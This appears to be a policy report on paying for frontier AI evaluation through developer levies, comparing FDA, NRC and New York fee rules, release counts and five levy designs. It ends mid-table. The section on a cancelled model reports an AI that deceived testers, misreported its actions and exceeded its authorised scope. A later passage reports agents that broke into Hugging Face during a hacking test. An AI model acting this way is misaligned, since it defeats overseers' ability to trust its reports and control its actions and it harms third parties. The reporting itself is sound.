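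The workload premise is sound in principle, because the FDA's capacity planning adjustment starts from the hours that reviewers record, so slow work can look like a need for more staff. But the amounts so far appear small, because hiring, workload and new posts together probably added only about 1% to the prescription-drug target for fiscal 2026. The FDA had also been spending less than its targets, partly because it couldn't hire enough people, which restrained its spending more than the formula did.

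The NRC's record also weakens the premise. The agency cut the hours it spends on licence renewals, although the residual fee would have covered its costs anyway. But its budget for operating reactors rose, partly because of contracts and an office move. An outside check on staff hours wouldn't have caught those costs, so someone has to examine the budget itself.

Longer records show growth, but not runaway growth:

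| Body | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Fiscal 1999 to 2026 | Budget up about 116%, against roughly 99% for consumer prices since 1997 |
| Universal Service Fund | 1999 to 2024 | Charges up about 14% after inflation |
| European Central Bank, bank supervision | 2019 to 2024 | Up 18% before inflation |

(The NRC comparison is rough. It sets the $449.6 million that the agency had to recover in 1999, then nearly its whole budget, against the full 2026 budget. The price figure comes from the inflation adjustment in the FDA's drug-fee law.)

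The measured growth in Universal Service Fund spending depends on the starting year. The Supreme Court majority started in 1999, while the dissent started in 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled after adjusting for inflation. The majority's starting point is fairer because some of the programmes were still starting up in 1998.

These records can't show what the same bodies would have spent without automatic recovery, though they do suggest that the argument's conclusion is overstated. Automatic recovery removes one reason to save money, but other limits can remain, such as a yearly vote on the budget or fixed rules about who qualifies for help. The argument is strongest against a regulator that sets both its budget and its charges, because no outside body has to approve the total.

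An inflation-adjusted ceiling like the CFPB's would restore some control, but it would work poorly for an AI evaluator if the number of models doubled, because the ceiling would not rise with the workload. The legislature could instead vote on the evaluator's fixed costs and let only the testing costs caused by releases rise automatically with the number of models.

### Keeping tax money in place

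The FDA's drug-fee law sets a minimum for tax-funded spending on drug review, so that legislators can't simply replace tax money with fees. The minimum is $295.0 million for fiscal 2026. If tax-funded spending falls too far below it, the FDA can't use its fees.

If tax-funded spending were exactly at the minimum, a $20 million cut without the condition would save the Treasury $20 million, and fees could replace the money. Under the condition, the same cut would make the programme lose access to all $1,556 million of its fee revenue. The law does allow a shortfall of up to 3%, or up to 5% if the FDA lowers later fees by the part beyond 3%.

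The condition protects drug companies from paying more for the same service and the FDA from having its fee income offset by cuts in taxpayer funding. But the minimum level of taxpayer funding rises only with consumer prices, so firms can end up paying for all the real growth, and the taxpayers' share can fall.

Threatening to block every fee is also dangerous when the fees fund a safety body. Suppose a government already spends $20 million a year of tax money on testing AI models, sets that amount as the minimum and adds a $30 million levy. If the legislature then cut the tax money by a tenth, to $18 million, an FDA-style condition would block the whole levy and leave the evaluator with $18 million instead of $48 million. A gentler version would reduce the levy by one dollar for every dollar of tax money cut. The evaluator would then have $46 million, and legislators would still lose two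 dollars of testing for each dollar they saved.

### What payers should be able to influence

Payers can influence how a regulator divides its costs without gaining influence over its work. Before setting the pipeline fees, the Department of Transportation consulted the industry's main trade associations, which preferred a charge per mile. About a third of those who later commented objected that a measure including the volume carried would be more accurate. The department kept the charge per mile because it was easy to administer and long, narrow pipelines needed at least as much enforcement. The choice affected what each operator paid, but Congress had already fixed the total.

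NRC licensees have a similar role. They can comment on the yearly fee rule, and the agency has to explain its decisions. But it often keeps its position, as it did when commenters wanted fee caps to start earlier.

The FDA's payers have more power because the same negotiations cover both the fees and the agency's promises about its work. The FDA also loses its authority to charge the fees if Congress doesn't renew it in time, so it has much more to lose from a failed negotiation than a company that only wants faster reviews. This arrangement may be acceptable for a regulator with hundreds of payers and firm legal standards for approving a drug, but it would be much riskier for an AI evaluator with five payers and tests that are still changing, because developers could offer more money in return for shorter tests.

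The danger is greatest where a number in the formula also determines how thorough a test can be. Suppose the formula allows 3,000 staff hours per model, and developers negotiate that down to 2,400. An evaluator testing ten models a year would lose 6,000 hours annually, or about four people's work. Its tests would become less thorough without anyone openly deciding to weaken them.

Developers should therefore have no say over the hours allowed per test, the choice of tests or the size of the reserve. They should also have no say over what counts as a new model, because a developer could avoid a test by calling a new model an update. The levy shouldn't expire on a fixed date, because developers could then gain leverage by waiting.

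Developers can reasonably have a say in how to split the shared costs and when payments fall due. A developer that argues for a measure favourable to itself will usually meet opposition from the others, who would have to pay the difference. Developers should also be able to see the accounts, correct their own bills and ask for an audit if they think the evaluator is wasting money. The legislature's auditor should choose who does the audit, since the evaluator has an interest in justifying its hours and the developers in cutting them.

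## How much the workload of frontier AI evaluation varies

An AI evaluator's workload depends on how many models developers release, how long each one takes to test, and how much other work comes up, such as investigating incidents. Public records are good enough to count releases once someone defines what counts as a release.

### A rule for counting

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, publishes a table of language models with their developers, release dates and scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In its documentation, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. That definition is hard to apply to recent models, because the compute column in Epoch AI's version-by-version data is blank for most closed ones. A rule based on scores is more practical:

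1. The model comes from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT and the "o" models), Google (Gemini), Meta (Llama and Muse) or xAI (Grok).
2. It scores within seven points of the best score that any model had reached by its release date.
3. Models that one developer releases on the same day or on consecutive days count once.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a model seven points behind is roughly six months behind. (Progress was slower before then, which makes the rule looser for early 2024.)

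Epoch took the data for the table on September 1, 2026, and the last entries date from August 13. The second quarter of 2026 is therefore the latest that the table covers in full. The right-hand column counts every release by the five developers in Epoch's table, however low its score, and the column of records counts only models that set a new best score:

| Quarter | Records | Within seven points | Every release |
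|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024, second | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2024, third | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2024, fourth | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2025, first | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 2025, second | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| 2025, third | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2025, fourth | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2026, first | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 2026, second | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Mean | 1.7 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Variance | 0.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Variance / mean | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

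The 17 records match the number of changes of lead since February 2024 in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

### Do releases come in clusters?

Releases probably do not cluster more than chance would produce. As in the reserve calculation, the ratio of variance to mean would be one if releases were independent and four if they came in batches of four. All three observed ratios are below one. Ten quarters is a small sample, so a true ratio of one could easily produce an observed ratio anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1, but a true ratio of four would rarely produce ratios this low.

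Shorter periods also show no clear sign of clustering, even though five releases came within 15 days in February 2026 after 50 days with none. If releases were independent, about four of the 30 months would have no release and one or two would have five or more. The table shows three months with none and one with five or more. Nine of the 57 gaps between consecutive releases lasted two days or less, compared with about eight expected if releases were independent. Releases can seem more clustered than they are because people tend to notice same-day launches more than quiet months.

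For an evaluator that sets its levy once a year, changes in the average number of releases are a bigger problem than variation around that average. Under the seven-point rule, there were 17 releases in 2024, 29 in 2025 and 25 in the 12 months to June 2026. An evaluator that based its 2025 plan on the 2024 count would have faced 71% more models than it expected. At an assumed $1.5 million each, the extra 12 would have cost $18 million, which is more than the $12.1 million reserve calculated for 24 independent cases a year.

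### How much the definition matters

Google accounts for much of the total in the busiest quarter. Between March 25 and June 17, 2025, it released five dated versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of which differ only in being labelled "experimental" and "preview". Epoch's main table merges some of these versions, and three count as releases under the seven-point rule, though Google would presumably have called them one model.

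Excluding later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash reduces the busiest quarter from ten releases to six, and no other quarter has more than six. The variance falls from 4.2 to 1.8. The total for 2025 falls from 29 to 24, still 41% more than in 2024.

A score threshold also creates borderline cases. In Epoch's September data, Gemini 3.5 Flash was 7.3 points behind the leader when it came out, so it doesn't count. It would have counted in an earlier edition, which put it 6.4 points behind. The gap changed because Epoch recalculates the scores as results come in, and each score has a margin of error of several points. This uncertainty is tolerable in a historical count, but a developer would have a fair complaint if it owed a fee because of a half-point revision.

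It also matters which developers the levy covers. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored higher than any Google, Meta or xAI model in the table, which runs to mid-August. A levy that excluded foreign developers would not cover models like Kimi K3, but the evaluator might still need to test them.

### The busy summer of 2026

All five developers released a model within 17 days in July 2026:

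- July 8: Grok 4.5
- July 9: GPT-5.6, in three sizes, and Muse Spark 1.1
- July 21: Gemini 3.6 Flash
- July 24: Claude Opus 5

All five companies released new models again within 30 days. Meta released its model on August 5, xAI on August 12 and Google on August 13. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

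The rest of September was also busy. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2 (iClarified, *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic's next launch, on September 22, was Claude Opus 5.5 (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). On September 30 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). A restricted launch should arguably count, because an evaluator would want to have tested Argon before anyone outside Google could use it.

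Adding those five launches to the eight in Epoch's table gives at least 13 releases of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, more than in any earlier quarter. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks of release, so the final number may be higher. Adding a quarter with 13 releases to the right-hand column would raise its ratio from 0.67 to 0.92, which is still no higher than expected if releases were independent.

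The releases have continued into October. DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a log of updates to a frontier-model tracker, dates Claude Haiku 5.5 to October 7.

### A cancelled model and two pauses

Developers can cancel a planned release at short notice. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards.

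Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, says OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra for ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, to do more complex tasks with less human involvement. In internal tests, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and didn't always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had improved in some respects, such as being less inclined to avoid tasks, but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave no new release date.

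A count of releases leaves out this model because tests led OpenAI to cancel it. An outside evaluator testing it at the same time would still have done most of its work. Although testing mattered most in this case, an evaluator that charged its fee on release would have earned nothing.

OpenAI also paused training twice. In August it paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks, and it put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused the training of its latest models again, and this time it also stopped evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools. OpenAI will resume training only once it is confident it has additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government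 Sites* (2026).

Possible pauses in releases are a reason not to rely too heavily on the low variance of the past ten quarters, when developers made most releases on their own schedules. If an incident or a new rule made several developers stop and restart together, an evaluator would get a quiet quarter followed by a very busy one.

### Work that a release count misses

Testing doesn't necessarily happen in the same quarter as the release. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and released it on April 16, 2025. An evaluator with early access might have finished most of its work before the quarter in which the release is counted.

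A single release can also need several rounds of testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tested two checkpoints of one model (copies saved at different points in its training). Epoch lists pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro separately from the final ones. It also has seven entries for Claude Opus 4.8, most of them for different settings that control how much the model reasons before it answers. An evaluator that tested only the lowest setting could miss what the model can do at the highest, so it may have to repeat at least its most important tests at more than one setting.

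Some models never appear in the count. Epoch's main table has no row for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the nonprofit METR tested in 2026. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, and a model can do damage at that stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities.

METR's investigation of that incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Reading all the messages and files at one minute each would take almost 1,200 hours, or most of a year's direct work for one person at the NRC. Investigators can use samples and software to read less, but METR could not have predicted from any release schedule that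 it would need to keep staff free in August.

A small update, by contrast, may need very little testing. The three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro counted under the seven-point rule scored between 143.0 and 145.8, so an evaluator could reasonably have tested the first one fully and run a short set of checks on the others.

But the evaluator can't tell from a model's name or size how much testing it needs. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest and cheapest tier. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by DemandSphere, Haiku 5.5 scored 72.4% on a test of using a computer, up from 15.7% for the previous Haiku, and 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from zero. An evaluator that gave the small tier a light check by default would have missed a large change. A sensible compromise is to run a short screening test on every model and use the results to choose which ones get the full test.

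Differences between cases make the workload more variable than the count. Suppose half the releases need 3,000 staff hours each and the other half are updates that need 600. Write N for the number of releases in a quarter, and suppose the hours for each one don't depend on N. Then:

variance of total hours = (mean of N × variance of hours per case) + (variance of N × (mean hours per case)²)

With the seven-point count, this is:

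(5.8 × 1,200²) + (4.18 × 1,800²) = 21.9 million

The standard deviation of the quarterly workload is about 4,700 hours, or 45% of the average of 10,440 hours. For the number of releases alone, it is 35% of the average. An investigation like METR's would add to these hours.

### Building new tests

An evaluator would have work to do even in a year with no releases, because its tests become too easy for the models it already evaluates. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were that long. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

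An evaluator can learn very little from five tasks. A model with a true success rate of 50% on such tasks would pass between one and four of the five about 94% of the time, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish it from a much weaker or much stronger model. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many tasks, which means adding 15.

Long tasks are also expensive to make, because the evaluator has to pay people to do them to find out how long they take. If three experts try each of 15 new 16-hour tasks, that takes 720 hours of expert time, not counting the work of designing and checking the tasks and building the software around them. When those tasks become too easy for models and the evaluator needs 32-hour tasks, the same exercise takes 1,440 hours.

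This cost depends on how fast models improve. Epoch found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If developers released half as many models but the best ones improved just as quickly, the evaluator would need new tests just as often. A single release can make a test obsolete for every later model, and the developer responsible has no more reason than its competitors to pay for the replacement.

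Test-building is easier to plan because the evaluator can choose when to do it. During a pause like OpenAI's, staff who would have been testing models can write new tasks instead. But this flexibility also makes test-building the easiest work to postpone in a busy quarter, and after several busy quarters in a row, the evaluator would be left with tests that no longer measure the newest models.

### What an evaluation costs

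The price of an evaluation is much less certain than the number of releases. It has three main parts:

cost per evaluation = (staff hours × hourly cost) + computing + expert contractors

For a levy, the evaluator would need an average for each part, plus a separate figure for building tests. Total budgets are a poor substitute because they don't show what an evaluation costs. Epoch AI (2026) raised more than $10 million in 2025, or about $345,000 for each of that year's 29 releases under the seven-point rule. But the amount raised may differ from the amount spent, and many of the more than one hundred outputs Epoch published that year had nothing to do with testing a particular model. Epoch also doesn't have the legal duties or security needs of an official evaluator.

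The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that California's proposed commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, but that figure also covers much more than testing. The two totals suggest a plausible scale for an organisation's budget. Neither shows how the cost splits between staff, computing and contractors, or how much evaluating another model would add.

The $1.5 million per model in the earlier examples is therefore an assumption, and the total depends heavily on it. With 25 releases a year, testing costs $12.5 million at $0.5 million per model, $37.5 million at $1.5 million and $75 million at $3 million. Five releases more or fewer than expected would change the middle figure by only $7.5 million. A new evaluator would learn more about the levy it needs from a year of careful time records and computing bills than from a better forecast of releases.

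## How AI developers are charged for oversight today

From January 1, 2027, New York will charge the largest AI developers a levy for the cost of overseeing them. Section 1428 of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form in March 2026, establishes the levy.

One sentence of the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates the levy. It requires the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks and cryptocurrency firms in the state, to charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect operating expenses of administering the act.

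### Who has to pay

A company pays the levy if it is a "large frontier developer", which means it meets two conditions. It has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a large company can't avoid the levy by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

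Smaller frontier developers pay no levy, but they must still publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 72 hours. The levy covers the administration of all the act's obligations, so large developers also pay for the state's work on small ones. This probably adds little to their bills while few small firms can afford to train such models.

A small increase in revenue can trigger a large charge if it takes a developer over the revenue threshold. For example, if five developers were splitting $7 million equally, a sixth whose revenue rose from $499 million to $501 million would go from owing nothing to owing about $1.17 million, and each of the others would owe about $233,000 less.

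If a developer pays late, the state can, after a hearing, charge it "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean that the state collects the debt, or that the developer owes the same amount again as a penalty. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the charge as recovery of unpaid assessments. On that reading, a developer that pays late owes nothing extra, because the section sets no interest. The penalty of $1,000 a day applies only to missing or false disclosure statements, and the attorney general's penalties of up to $3 million don't cover non-payment. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share, which is a stronger sanction.

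### An office with no spending history

The levy funds a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within DFS. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA, a local radio station, reported that existing DFS staff were already working on the act and that more people would join DIGIT within months.

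DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register. DFS therefore has to plan the first year's bills without a full year of cost data, and it may not know until the deadline how many developers will share the costs. The act also doesn't settle whether DFS can charge developers for the portal and the hiring, which came before the developers' obligations began.

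DIGIT can easily forecast part of its workload. Large developers normally send it a quarterly summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so five developers would send at most about 20 a year. Incident reports are much harder to predict, and members of the public can file them too. The frequency of model releases affects DIGIT's workload less than it would an evaluator's, because developers publish their own reports on new models and don't need DIGIT's approval to release them.

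The levy also depends on the act surviving. A federal executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks New York's could be a prime target. If a court suspended the act, DIGIT could lose its income while it still had staff to pay.

### What section 1428 leaves open

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act doesn't say in proportion to what. Suppose DIGIT costs $7 million a year, and five imaginary developers have the revenue and new models shown here. The last three columns give what each would owe, in millions of dollars:

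| Developer | Revenue ($bn) | New models | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 3 | 1.4 | 4.00 | 1.5 |
| B | 200 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.00 | 0.5 |
| C | 60 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| D | 35 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Developer A would pay 80 times as much as E if DFS charged by revenue, and three times as much if it charged by number of models. Counting models follows the workload most closely, but it only changes how developers split the total, which still depends on what DIGIT spends.

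The act has no rule for surpluses or shortfalls. The department may collect money only to "defray" operating expenses, so returning a surplus would be natural, but the act doesn't specify when, or whether a developer that has since left would get its share. An operating reserve is harder to fit into the wording, because money held back for next year isn't obviously an expense of this one. The act sets no cap on fees or on the total. If DIGIT needs more staff, developers owe more, and section 1428 doesn't require anyone outside the department to approve the increase.

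The department could settle much of this without new legislation because the act lets the office make rules to implement it. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's equivalent law gives its agency no such general power. DFS has issued guidance on some deadlines, and National Law Review reports that the quarterly summaries are due within 30 days of each quarter's end. Its guide for developers warns them to plan for assessment payments but gives no rate, formula or due date.

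### The department's rule for cryptocurrency firms

DFS already has a formula for sharing the cost of overseeing a young industry. New York began licensing virtual-currency businesses in 2015 but at first could not charge them for supervision. A 2022 law allowed it to do so, and the department adopted an assessment rule in April 2023. These firms now pay for their own supervision, as other firms the department regulates generally do, according to Arnold & Porter's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* (2023).

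Under the rule, each firm's yearly assessment has two parts:

assessment = supervisory component + regulatory component

The supervisory component depends on the firm's size. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*, DFS sorts firms into small, medium and large on two measures, the value of the currency they hold for customers and the number of transactions they made in New York in the previous calendar year. For the transaction measure, the department takes 5%, 15% or 30% of all its supervisory hours, depending on the firm's size, divides by the number of licensed firms and multiplies by an hourly rate. According to *NYDFS Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (Cabral, Weed and Castaneda, 2023), the rate covers average staff pay and benefits plus a multiplier for overhead, which the department's head sets.

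The department calculates the regulatory component by subtracting the supervisory component from its total operating cost and dividing the remainder by the number of firms, according to the text in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*.

Suppose DIGIT used this formula for an office that costs $10 million, of which $6 million is supervisory hours at the hourly rate. There are three large developers and two small ones, and the office uses two measures of size with the same percentages:

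1. Each large developer owes 30% of $6 million, divided by five, on each measure. That makes $0.72 million.
2. Each small one owes 5% of $6 million, divided by five, on each measure. That makes $0.12 million.
3. These charges raise $2.4 million, which leaves $7.6 million, or $1.52 million each.
4. A large developer therefore pays $2.24 million and a small one $1.64 million.

The large developer pays only 37% more because most of the cost is in the equal part. If the firms of each size instead split their percentage among themselves, a large developer would pay $2.36 million and a small one $1.46 million. A higher overhead multiplier would move some of the cost from small developers to large ones but, like a higher hourly rate at the NRC, wouldn't raise the total.

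The rule also corrects for surpluses and shortfalls. Consumer Finance Monitor's *NYDFS Releases Final Regulations Implementing Virtual Currency Licensee Assessments* (2023) says that firms get five bills a year. The department bases four quarterly bills on its expected costs and uses the fifth to adjust for its actual costs. If it expected to spend $10 million and spent $12 million, it would bill firms a total of $2.5 million each quarter and $2 million in the final round. This suits a new office better than the European Central Bank's method of billing after the year ends, because most of the money arrives while the office is spending it.

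The measures of size would have to change, but one of the department's earlier choices may help. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New York Department of Financial Services Adopts Virtual Currency Assessments Regulation* (2023) reports that DFS considered the total value of the currency a firm held a better guide to how much oversight it needed than the funds of New York customers alone. The same reasoning would favour measuring an AI developer's worldwide activity, since a dangerous model needs as much attention even if most of its users live outside New York.

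DFS also has clearer authority to charge overhead to AI developers than to cryptocurrency firms. The 2022 law, as Justia quotes it, limits the cryptocurrency assessment to expenses "solely attributable" to regulating those firms, whereas the RAISE Act expressly includes indirect costs.

### Can the levy pay for model testing?

The levy pays for "administering the obligations imposed by this article". The article requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents and summarise their own assessments, but it does not require anyone to submit a model for testing. A standing state programme to test every new frontier model would be hard to describe as administering those obligations.

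Some testing might qualify, because the act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed that its model couldn't help with a cyberattack and DIGIT had reason to doubt it, testing that claim would arguably be part of enforcing the act. DIGIT could still test only models it could get access to, and the act doesn't require developers to provide access. DIGIT can add reporting and publication requirements by rule, but requiring a developer to hand over an unreleased model would go much further than requiring it to report information.

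New York has put its testing in a separate body that doesn't depend on the levy. The Center for AI Responsibility and Research, at Binghamton University, started with $25 million of state research capital and $30 million from donors led by Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda, according to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The Paypers reports that the center will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

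The $55 million is start-up money, not a yearly budget, and capital funding usually pays for buildings and equipment rather than salaries. At the $1.5 million per model assumed in earlier examples, the whole $30 million gift would pay for testing 20 models, fewer than the 25 that developers released under the seven-point rule in the year to June 2026. The centre's money may go further because, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, more than 80 New York scientists will contribute and the centre can use the computers of Empire AI, a public-private partnership. Engadget also notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It therefore can't do the pre-release testing that an evaluation levy would fund.

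DIGIT could use levy money to pay the centre to review safety frameworks. The act requires those frameworks, so reviewing them fits its wording much better than testing models does. Paying the centre to test models regularly would probably need an amendment. That is possible, since WRFA reports that Hochul has said she will explore ways to build on the act.

### Who pays elsewhere

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires developers to buy independent audits of their safety compliance. An auditor can charge more for a developer with more to check, so Illinois needs no residual fee or true-up, and extra work on one developer's audit doesn't raise another's bill.

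But an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client, and the state has less control over how thorough the audit is than if it did the work itself. Shared work, such as developing better methods, is also harder to fund. An auditor that spends $2 million on it has to recover the money through its prices, and a competitor that spends nothing can undercut it. A register of auditors, California's approach, could screen out unqualified firms, but those on it would still depend on clients for income.

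California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives developers 15 days to report incidents. It has no equivalent of section 1428, so the state budget pays for administering it.

The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission and runs on the EU budget. The AI Act doesn't require model developers to pay a supervisory fee like the one large online platforms pay under the Digital Services Act. A company that owns both a platform and a frontier model can therefore owe the Commission a fee for supervising the platform but not the model.

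The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to doing the work that an evaluation levy would fund, because it tests models before release. Taxpayers fund it, and developers give it access to their models by agreement. Neither its income nor the AI Office's rises when developers release more models, so extra work has to wait, replace other work or rely on more public money.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What happens when the workload rises |
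|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act levy | Large developers | They share the higher costs |
| Binghamton centre | Donors and the state | Nothing, unless someone gives more |
| Illinois audits | The audited developer | The auditor can charge that developer more |
| California's SB 53 | State taxpayers | The state spends more or does less |
| EU AI Office | The EU budget | The EU spends more or the office does less |
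| UK AI Security Institute | UK taxpayers | The government spends more or the institute does less |

### An earlier proposal for a levy

California considered charging frontier developers before New York did. Early versions of SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have created a state division to oversee frontier models and let it charge fees to cover its reasonable costs. Legislators dropped the division before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed.

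Like section 1428, the proposal tied fees to the regulator's costs but had no workload adjuster. It also covered different work, because the division would have received developers' safety certifications rather than tested every model itself. A "reasonable costs" limit would have given developers grounds to challenge an excessive fee, but it wouldn't have determined what the division should charge if there were twice as many models as it had planned for.

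## Five levy designs compared over four years of AI releases

This invented example compares five kinds of levy when the number of AI releases varies from year to year. An AI evaluator spends $60 million a year on staff, secure computers and test-building, regardless of how many models are released. Each evaluation adds $1 million. Five developers split every levy equally. The evaluator expects 20 releases a year but gets 20, 34, 8 and 26 over four years, so its annual costs are $80 million, $94 million, $68 million and $86 million. Releases vary more here than in Epoch's data, so the example is closer to a stress test than a forecast.

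The $1 million is roughly the cost of 3,000 staff hours at $337 each, the NRC's rate for the year (NRC, 2026). Computing could add a lot to that. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 of tokens, the units in which developers bill for use of their models, and that OpenAI paid for them.

The five designs are:

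- A release fee of $4 million per model, which would raise $80 million from 20 releases.
- A fixed levy of $80 million a year.
- A true-up levy, which is $80 million minus the balance carried over from the year before.
- An averaging levy, which is $60 million plus $1 million times the average number of releases in the three previous years. There were 20 releases in each year before the start.
- A reserve levy of $80 million, with 12 weeks of planned spending ($18.5 million) in hand at the start. If the reserve ends a year outside a band of 8 to 16 weeks ($12.3 million to $24.6 million), the next levy tops it up or refunds it to the nearest edge.

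The other four designs start with no reserve. Each cell in the lower rows gives the year's income and then the closing balance, in millions of dollars:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 20 | 34 | 8 | 26 |
| Cost | 80 | 94 | 68 | 86 |
| Release fee | 80 / 0 | 136 / +42 | 32 / +6 | 104 / +24 |
| Fixed levy | 80 / 0 | 80 / -14 | 80 / -2 | 80 / -8 |
| True-up levy | 80 / 0 | 80 / -14 | 94 / +12 | 68 / -6 |
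| Averaging levy | 80 / 0 | 80 / -14 | 84.7 / +2.7 | 80.7 / -2.7 |
| Reserve levy | 80 / +18.5 | 80 / +4.5 | 87.8 / +24.3 | 80 / +18.3 |

### What the four years show

The release fee never runs short here, but only because the busy year came before the quiet one. If years two and three were swapped, the evaluator would raise $32 million in year two, less than the $60 million it has to spend before it tests anything, and would end that year $36 million short. Developers also pay $24 million more over the four years than the evaluator spends, because each of the eight releases above the plan brings in $4 million and costs $1 million.

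Recalculating the fee every year from the latest count would make it worse. After a year with eight releases, the evaluator would divide $68 million by eight and charge $8.5 million per model. The 26 releases that followed would raise $221 million.

The FDA's drug fees show a milder version of this. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA Fees Push Higher In FY 2024, While Biosimilar Fees Race Downward* reports that they rose by nearly 25% for fiscal 2024, partly because the number of paying applications dropped sharply in fiscal 2022. For fiscal 2025 the FDA used a ten-year average to limit the effect of these swings, according to Citeline's *US FDA Corrects Errors, Limits PDUFA Application Fee Increase*. The FDA also had to correct its earlier counts, which had left out refunds and waivers.

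The fixed, true-up and averaging levies all end year two $14 million short, since none of them can raise more money until year three. If the evaluator can't borrow, then at $1 million per evaluation, 14 of the 34 models would have to wait or go out untested. Under the fixed levy, the evaluator would catch up on most of them in year three but would have eight untested models by the end of year four.

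The true-up levy is highest in the year with the fewest releases. Because the plan stays at $80 million, each year's levy equals the previous year's cost, so developers pay $94 million in the year with eight releases and $68 million in the year with 26. Averaging reduces the changes to a few million dollars.

Under the reserve levy, the balance drops to less than three weeks of spending in year two, and the next levy rises by $7.8 million to refill it. That increase also comes in the quiet year, but it is only slightly more than half the increase under the true-up. Each developer's bill rises from $16 million to $17.6 million and then falls back.

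The comparison favors the reserve levy because it starts with $18.5 million, or $3.7 million per developer, that someone had to provide. If the release fee and the fixed and averaging levies started with the same money, they wouldn't run out in these four years either. The true-up levy still would, because it treats an opening balance as a surplus. It would cut the first year's levy to $61.5 million and end year two $14 million short. The band matters more after these four years, because a fixed levy with the same opening reserve would end year four with less than seven weeks of spending left and no rule to rebuild the reserve.

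### When the evaluator's costs or payers change

A run of good and bad years tests only the cash balance. A lasting change also tests whether the charge responds, and how soon:

| Design | Standing cost rises by half | One payer leaves | Releases double for good |
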